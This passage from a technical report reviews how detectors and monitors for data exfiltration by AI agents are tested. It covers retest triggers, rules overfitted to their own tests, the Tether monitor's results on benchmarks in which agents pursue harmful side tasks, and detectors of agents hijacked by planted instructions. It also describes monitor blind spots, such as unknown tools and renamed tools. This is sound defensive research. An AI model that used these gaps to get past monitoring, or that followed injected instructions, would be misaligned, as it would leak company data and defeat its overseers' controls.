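The next test comes an average of T/2 days after the break. The team needs an average of 1/p tests to find the fault, and each test after the first adds T days. The sum is T/2 + T(1/p − 1), which equals the formula.

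| Chance that a test reveals the break | Monthly tests | Weekly tests | Daily tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 days | 3.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 50% | 45 days | 10.5 days | 1.5 days |
| 25% | 105 days | 24.5 days | 3.5 days |

The probability that a test reveals a fault is below 100% when the fault affects only some situations. In the coding agent test, the missing destination field affected 6 of the 24 combinations. If the team ran all 24 once a month, every round would reveal the fault, but it would go undetected for 15 days on average. If the team ran one randomly chosen combination every day, each test would have only a 25% chance of revealing the fault, but it would go undetected for just 3.5 days on average. The daily schedule takes 30 trials a month, compared with 24 for the monthly one. Repeating the same combination every day could miss the fault indefinitely, because that combination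 might not be affected.

To estimate a new rule's miss rate, a team needs to run many trials in a short period, because the agent may change if the trials take months. After that, one or two varied trials a day can show whether something has broken.

A known change should trigger a test at once:

| Change | Possible effect | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent completes the same task with different programs | Staged transfers across all tasks |
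| New tool | The destination appears in another field or nowhere | A staged transfer with that tool |
| New agent version or log format | The logs lack a field that the rule reads | A staged transfer, followed by new recordings for replay |
| New version of the SIEM or an add-on | The SIEM parses old records differently | Replay of raw logs |
| New exclusion or allowlist entry | The rule ignores more than intended | Saved events close to the excluded one |
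| New credential format | A pattern no longer matches | A saved event with the new format |

Without automatic replay, companies may leave faults in place because they are afraid to upgrade. Splunk's *Improving your security detection development processes* describes companies that don't dare to upgrade because they may have hundreds of apps and add-ons whose versions affect one another. Automatic replay on a copy of the system shows which rules an upgrade would break.

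Teams can also automate the triggers. Elastic computes a fingerprint of each rule's text, so any edit produces a different value and a new version number. This detects changes only to the rule itself. A team could also fingerprint the agent's configuration, its list of tools and the allowlist, and start the relevant tests when one changes. Scheduled tests are still necessary because an AI vendor may change a model without any visible change on the company's machines.

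### Rules that fit their own tests

The main objection to this testing is that teams adjust their rules until the tests pass. Elastic's rule authors write each rule and its staged test together, so a perfect pass rate is almost guaranteed at release. A pass shows that the rule works as its author intended, but recall depends on events the author didn't think of.

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) shows that rules can pass a syntax check and match the findings they were written from, yet miss most new cases. A program used 23 templates to turn findings from simulated attacks into Sigma rules. All 17 rules it produced were valid and could be translated for two SIEMs. The rules for attacks on language models were then tested on two sets of harmful requests that weren't used to write them. They fired on 30% of one set and 14% of the other, and also on 7.7% of harmless examples. These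 figures can't predict the recall of an exfiltration rule, because the rules are starting points for a person to improve and don't deal with outbound traffic.

The usual remedy is to hold some scenarios back. Someone other than the rule's author writes them, and the author sees only the final result. If the rule fails and the author studies the scenario to repair it, that scenario joins the ordinary tests and a new one replaces it. The pass rate on the ordinary tests should be 100%, because any failure means that something has broken. The pass rate on the held-back scenarios will usually be lower, but it is a better estimate of recall.

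Coding agents make it easier to vary the scenarios, since the same task can lead to different commands in each run. But a team that writes all its own scenarios will still tend to test for the same kinds of leak it had in mind when writing its rules. GitLab gets some of its tests from its red team, the employees who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Elastic's daily malware samples come from outside and keep changing, so they are closer to a held-out test. It would be hard to do the same for exfiltration by AI agents because, unlike malware samples, confirmed cases are still rare.

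## Tests on agent runs: new agents, new tools and rare attacks

Because confirmed cases of exfiltration by agents are rare, researchers test detectors on agent runs that they stage or record themselves. Of three such studies from October and November 2026, one aimed to find agents a company has not approved, another to block harmful actions by coding agents, and the third to recognise agents hijacked by an outsider's instructions.

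### Agents without a product name

A rule that requires an agent among a process's ancestors works only if the system recognises the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* tests this step on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, small programs written for the study. Most contact a real AI service every few seconds with an invalid key and send harmless commands to a shell.

The nine harmless workloads include five developer tasks, such as installing a package, and three "behavioural twins". A twin runs the same script as one of the agents but contacts an ordinary service, such as Python's package index. The ninth workload had caused a false alarm in an earlier version of the study's own detector.

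The researchers compared four detectors, all with hand-written conditions:

| Detector | Condition | Agents found | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product signature | The program has the file name of a known AI tool | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | A language runtime such as Python has an encrypted web connection and a shell below it | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
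| Any-process rule | The same, for any program | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | Signs of an AI service or tool, combined with behaviour | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signature detector missed all 12 agents because none of them is a known product. It did find the real AI tools on the same laptop. Elastic's list of 38 program names would also miss an agent that an employee wrote.

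Both behavioural rules missed an agent that ran its model on the laptop and so needed no outside connection. They also missed an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule missed a third agent because the name of its runtime was not on the rule's list.

The false alerts came from the package installation and all three twins. No adjustment to these rules could separate the twins from their agents. Let β(p) be everything a detector can observe about the behaviour of program p, such as its child processes and the timing of its connections. If agent a and twin b behave identically, then β(a) = β(b), and any detector f that uses only behaviour gives

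f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

It has to flag both or neither. According to the study, real agents and real automation differ in ways a richer detector could use, such as the timing of a model's responses, but the study's two rules check only for connections and child processes.

### Why the intervals are wide

The 95% confidence intervals for the interpreter rule are 0.39 to 0.91 for precision and 0.43 to 0.95 for recall. For the any-process rule, they are 0.42 to 0.92 for precision and 0.52 to 0.98 for recall.

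The intervals are wide because the interpreter rule raised only 13 alerts, 9 of them correct. If the rule's true precision were 0.39, at least 9 of 13 alerts would still be correct about once in 40 tries. The researchers repeated the test five times, but with the same 21 programs, so the repetitions don't narrow the intervals.

The any-process rule found one more agent than the interpreter rule. Its recall can't be lower, because it is the same rule with one condition removed, but 12 agents are too few to estimate the size of the difference. The table doesn't show the false positives that came from removing the condition. On the laptop's everyday programs, the any-process rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

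The intervals also assume that the 21 programs are a random sample, but the researchers chose them. Because the interpreter rule flags every twin, its precision would have been 0.90 (9/10) with no twins and 0.45 (9/20) with ten. Neither figure would measure how often the rule's alerts are correct in a company.

### From finding an agent to finding exfiltration

Agent Detector avoids flagging the twins because it tries to identify the remote service from recent name lookups or from address ranges that belong to one provider. It then checks whether the same program also runs a shell.

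Agent Detector's perfect score is less certain than it looks. It found two of the agents in only three of the five repetitions, and the researchers had corrected it after seeing its errors on 5 of the 21 programs. They also counted any medium-confidence sign of AI use as a success. If they had required evidence that the program both contacted a model and ran a shell, Agent Detector would have found 10 of the 12 agents, the same number as the any-process rule.

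Timing is also a problem, because the test scanned each agent seconds after it started, but the planned schedule is one scan an hour. Some AI providers share their addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector can identify them only from a recent name lookup. In a six-minute experiment with four such providers, it could not identify any connection after 295 seconds. In another experiment, 15 of 40 scans at random times found an agent that connected only intermittently. A sensor that runs continuously could keep its own record of name lookups, but it would cost more.

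The detector also depends on a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. An earlier version lacked an address range that Anthropic had documented, so the catalogue, like Elastic's allowlist, needs regular updates.

A correct alert in these tests meant only that an agent was present. The synthetic agents sent no company data, so none of these figures measures detection of exfiltration. An unapproved agent may do only harmless work, and approved agents can also leak data such as customer lists.

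An exfiltration rule that applies only to recognised agents misses harmful transfers by other agents. If the system recognises 75% of agents and the rule catches 80% of harmful transfers by those agents, it catches 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of harmful transfers by all agents, assuming the two rates are independent. A rule that applies to every program, such as Elastic's rule on suspicious web services, doesn't depend on recognising agents.

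### A rule that remembers a file read

A stateful rule keeps a note of earlier events, so unlike an ordinary Sigma rule it can require that an agent read a secret file and then opened a connection:

```
at the start:                 exposed = no
agent reads a secret file:    exposed = yes
agent opens a connection:     block if exposed = yes
                              and the host is outside the company
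```

| Event | `exposed` afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent connects to a code-hosting site | No | Allowed |
| The agent reads a file of customer records | Yes | Allowed |
| The agent connects to the same site | Yes | Blocked |

The two connections can look identical in the network log, so a rule that uses only the connection record would have to allow both or block both.

This simple version would also block every later connection, including a harmless package download. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor for coding agents that keeps more detailed notes. It gives each file one of four labels, which in rising order are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. It also keeps a label for what the agent itself has seen:

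new agent label = the higher of (old agent label, label of the file read)

When a program copies a file without showing its contents to the agent, the copy gets the original's label and the agent's label stays the same. An upload to an outside host is allowed only if neither the agent's label nor the file's is above Internal.

In the paper's main example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the report file and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, but would still let the agent upload a separate public file. The experiments use a stricter policy for files labelled Secret, which the agent cannot read at all.

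To write a rule that instead searches a log of past events for the steps from the inventory to the upload, an author would have to list every possible sequence. With m kinds of copying action and up to k copies in a row, there are m + m² + … + mᵏ sequences, or 39 if both numbers are 3. A broader rule could block every file written after anyone read the inventory, but it would also block unrelated public files. Labels need only one rule because each copy passes the label on.

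Tether can block a command's effects as well as raise alerts. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the system calls and holds any web request. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether keeps the changes and sends the request; otherwise it discards both.

### Tether's results on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software work on larger services. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs, while in the others it also had a harmful side task.

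The researchers compared Tether with an open-source version of the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, once with its default instructions and once with Tether's policy added:

| Monitor | Recall, MonitoringBenchHonest | False-positive rate | Recall, LinuxArena | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
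| Classifier, default | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Classifier with Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether did better on both measures in the first benchmark. In LinuxArena, the classifier with the added policy missed two harmful runs but blocked only a third as many harmless runs.

Tether wrongly blocked 74 harmless runs in total:

| Reason for the block | Runs |
|---|---|
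| The agent edited a protected file without being asked to | 50 |
| The agent contacted a host that the task had not declared | 7 |
| A broad file search opened sensitive or secret files | 17 |

In the 17 search cases, the agent ran a command such as `grep -r` over the whole disk, which opens every file but prints only the lines that match the search text. Tether can detect that the program read a secret file, but not whether anything from that file reached the agent. It therefore treats the secret as having reached the agent and blocks what the agent does next. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of monitoring through system calls, because finding out what reached the agent would require the command's output. An exclusion for `grep` would remove these blocks, but it would also exempt searches that do print a secret.

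The other 57 are closer to benign triggers, because the agent did what the policy forbids. Sistla and colleagues consider those blocks justified but suggest that Tether could ask the user instead.

### What the 100% leaves out

The recall figure covers only runs whose actions Tether can trace and interpret. The researchers left out runs they couldn't replay and runs that relied on background processes or databases. They also note that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs would need a language model to judge the content, for example because the agent made a harmful change to a file it was allowed to edit. A stricter policy could block many background and database actions without interpreting them, but the false-positive rates in the table don't account for that policy.

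The 199 harmful runs in MonitoringBenchHonest also share only four side tasks, so they provide much less independent evidence than 199 unrelated runs would. The policy covers protected files and administrator rights as well as outbound data, so the 100% recall isn't for exfiltration alone.

The policy consists of 24 explicit rules that a person can read and edit. A language model proposed versions, and the team tested them on benchmark runs and revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The same rules then applied to every task, with file labels and permitted hosts taken from the task descriptions. The scores therefore show that one policy can fit both benchmarks, but not how it would perform on runs that played no part in its development.

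Sistla and colleagues also proved mathematically that the policy never lets data labelled Secret leave the local network. This is stronger than a test because it covers every possible sequence of the actions in Tether's model. But the proof applies to actions as Tether records and interprets them, so it addresses the matching part of effective coverage, and logging and parsing still need tests. The team tested both, and found and repaired several tracing errors.

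### Hijacked agents and rare attacks

An agent can also leak data by following instructions that an outsider has placed in a web page, email or other tool result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors that read the record of a finished run and decide whether the agent was hijacked in this way.

The tests use two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 runs that a language model wrote, with 103 tools in five fields of work. AgentDojo provides recordings of five real models, and the main test on these recordings has 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones.

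| Detector | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the number of calls, without tool names | Trained on examples |
| Combined model | The same features and a count of calls to each known tool | Trained on examples |
| Sequence model | The order of the tools and the ten features | Trained on examples |
| Step model | The content of each step, converted to numbers | Trained on examples |
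| Text model | All words in the run | Trained on examples |
| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the agent's actions | A general language model follows a written prompt |
| String match | Five fixed strings | Hand-written |

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, which makes it convenient for benchmarks but also means that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alerts.

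The combined model has an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At a threshold chosen on the training data, its recall is 77.1% and its false-positive rate is 19.2%. About half the test runs are hijacked, so roughly 80% of its alerts are correct. Abbasi and colleagues calculate from these two rates that if only 2% of runs were hijacked, precision would fall to 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each correct one. The sequence model does better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the 2% attack rate.

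The choice of harmless runs matters almost as much. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, the combined model's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

This gap is common in published tests. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

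### Tools and benchmarks absent from training

The researchers imitated new tools by replacing some tool names in the test runs with a marker for "unknown". They measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test whose tool also appeared in training.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour model | Combined model | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

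The sequence model has the highest AUROC of the three models when every tool is known and the lowest when every tool is unknown. The behaviour model's AUROC stays the same because it doesn't use tool names. The combined model loses its advantage over the behaviour model by the time about half the calls go to unknown tools.

As coverage falls from 100% to zero, the sequence model's false-positive rate at the same threshold also rises from 4.5% to 73.7%, which makes its alerts much less usable. The main cause is that the training data contained no unknown tools, so the model never learned to handle the marker for them. When the researchers hid 20% of the tool names during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794.

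Moving to another benchmark was harder still. The next table gives the AUROC on AgentDojo for models trained on other AgentDojo tasks and for those trained on AgentDrift:

| Detector | Trained on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| Combined model | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| Sequence model | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Step model | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Text model | 0.996 | 0.520 |

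None of the models trained on AgentDrift did measurably better than guessing. The first column shows that they could learn to recognise AgentDojo's attacks, so the failure comes from the change of benchmark. The tools, the kinds of attack, the source of the runs and the definition of a hijacked run all changed together, so the study can't show which matters most.

The text model's near-perfect score within each benchmark is probably misleading. In AgentDrift's training data, the word "2026" appears in 74.2% of ordinary harmless runs but only 4.6% of hijacked ones. A model can use this difference to score well on AgentDrift, but the difference would not help it detect hijacked runs in a company.

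AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.930 with one language model and 0.934 with another. These scores may be optimistic because Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo. With the first model, AlignmentCheck's yes-or-no decisions would have a precision of only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With the second, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

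The study also tests detector transfer in only one direction, from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, and one model produced 81.3% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs. Some of the attacks aim to stop the agent's work rather than obtain data, so a correct alert does not always indicate exfiltration.

### What this implies for hand-written rules

The study's only hand-written detector is a string match for five pieces of text that AgentDojo uses in its attacks. At least one appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and none appears in harmless runs, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also appear in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed. The rule therefore detects AgentDojo's wording rather than successful hijacks, and Abbasi and colleagues present it as evidence of how the benchmark was built.

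The results therefore don't show whether hand-written rules cope better or worse with new tools than trained models do. The review of 11 evaluations includes some rule-based detectors, but the researchers didn't run them. The sequence model failed mainly because of an input it never learned to interpret, a problem that written rules don't have.

A rule can have a similar weakness if it requires a particular tool name. Claude Code renamed its `Task` tool, so a rule that requires the old name stops alerting, whereas the sequence model produced many false alerts.

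Teams can apply two of the study's methods directly to rules. They can report precision at a stated attack rate and list the kinds of harmless run in the test. They can also measure a version of tool coverage, such as the share of an agent's tool calls that go to tools the rule's author has tested. If that share falls from 95% to 60% after an update, the old recall figure no longer covers most of what the agent might do with its new tools.

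### Three definitions of a correct alert

The three studies would judge the same event differently:

| Event | Unapproved-agent detector | Tether | Hijacked-agent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved agent runs tests and sends no company data out | Should alert | Should allow it | Should not alert |
| An approved agent sends a sensitive file to an outside host at its user's request | Should not alert | Should block it | Should not alert |
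| An approved agent follows planted instructions and deletes a calendar entry | Should not alert | Should block it only if the policy forbids the deletion | Should alert |

Only the second event involves data leaving the company, and two of the three detectors would be right to ignore it.

The scores also come from different mixtures of events. The 12 synthetic agents make up 57% of the programs in their test, while harmful runs make up 18% of Tether's. Converting the scores to a common attack rate doesn't make them comparable. If 2% of runs were harmful, Tether's recall and overall false-positive rate would give a precision of about 30%, compared with 7.6% for the combined model. But Tether's figure leaves out every run it can't trace, and its harmful runs involve coding agents with a side task rather than agents that an outsider has hijacked.

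Running all the detectors on one of the existing datasets wouldn't work either. AgentDrift's runs are text written by a language model, so there are no system calls for Tether to read. The synthetic agents on the Windows laptop never handled a sensitive file. A team could compare the detectors better on its own staged transfers, provided each trial produces the records each detector reads.
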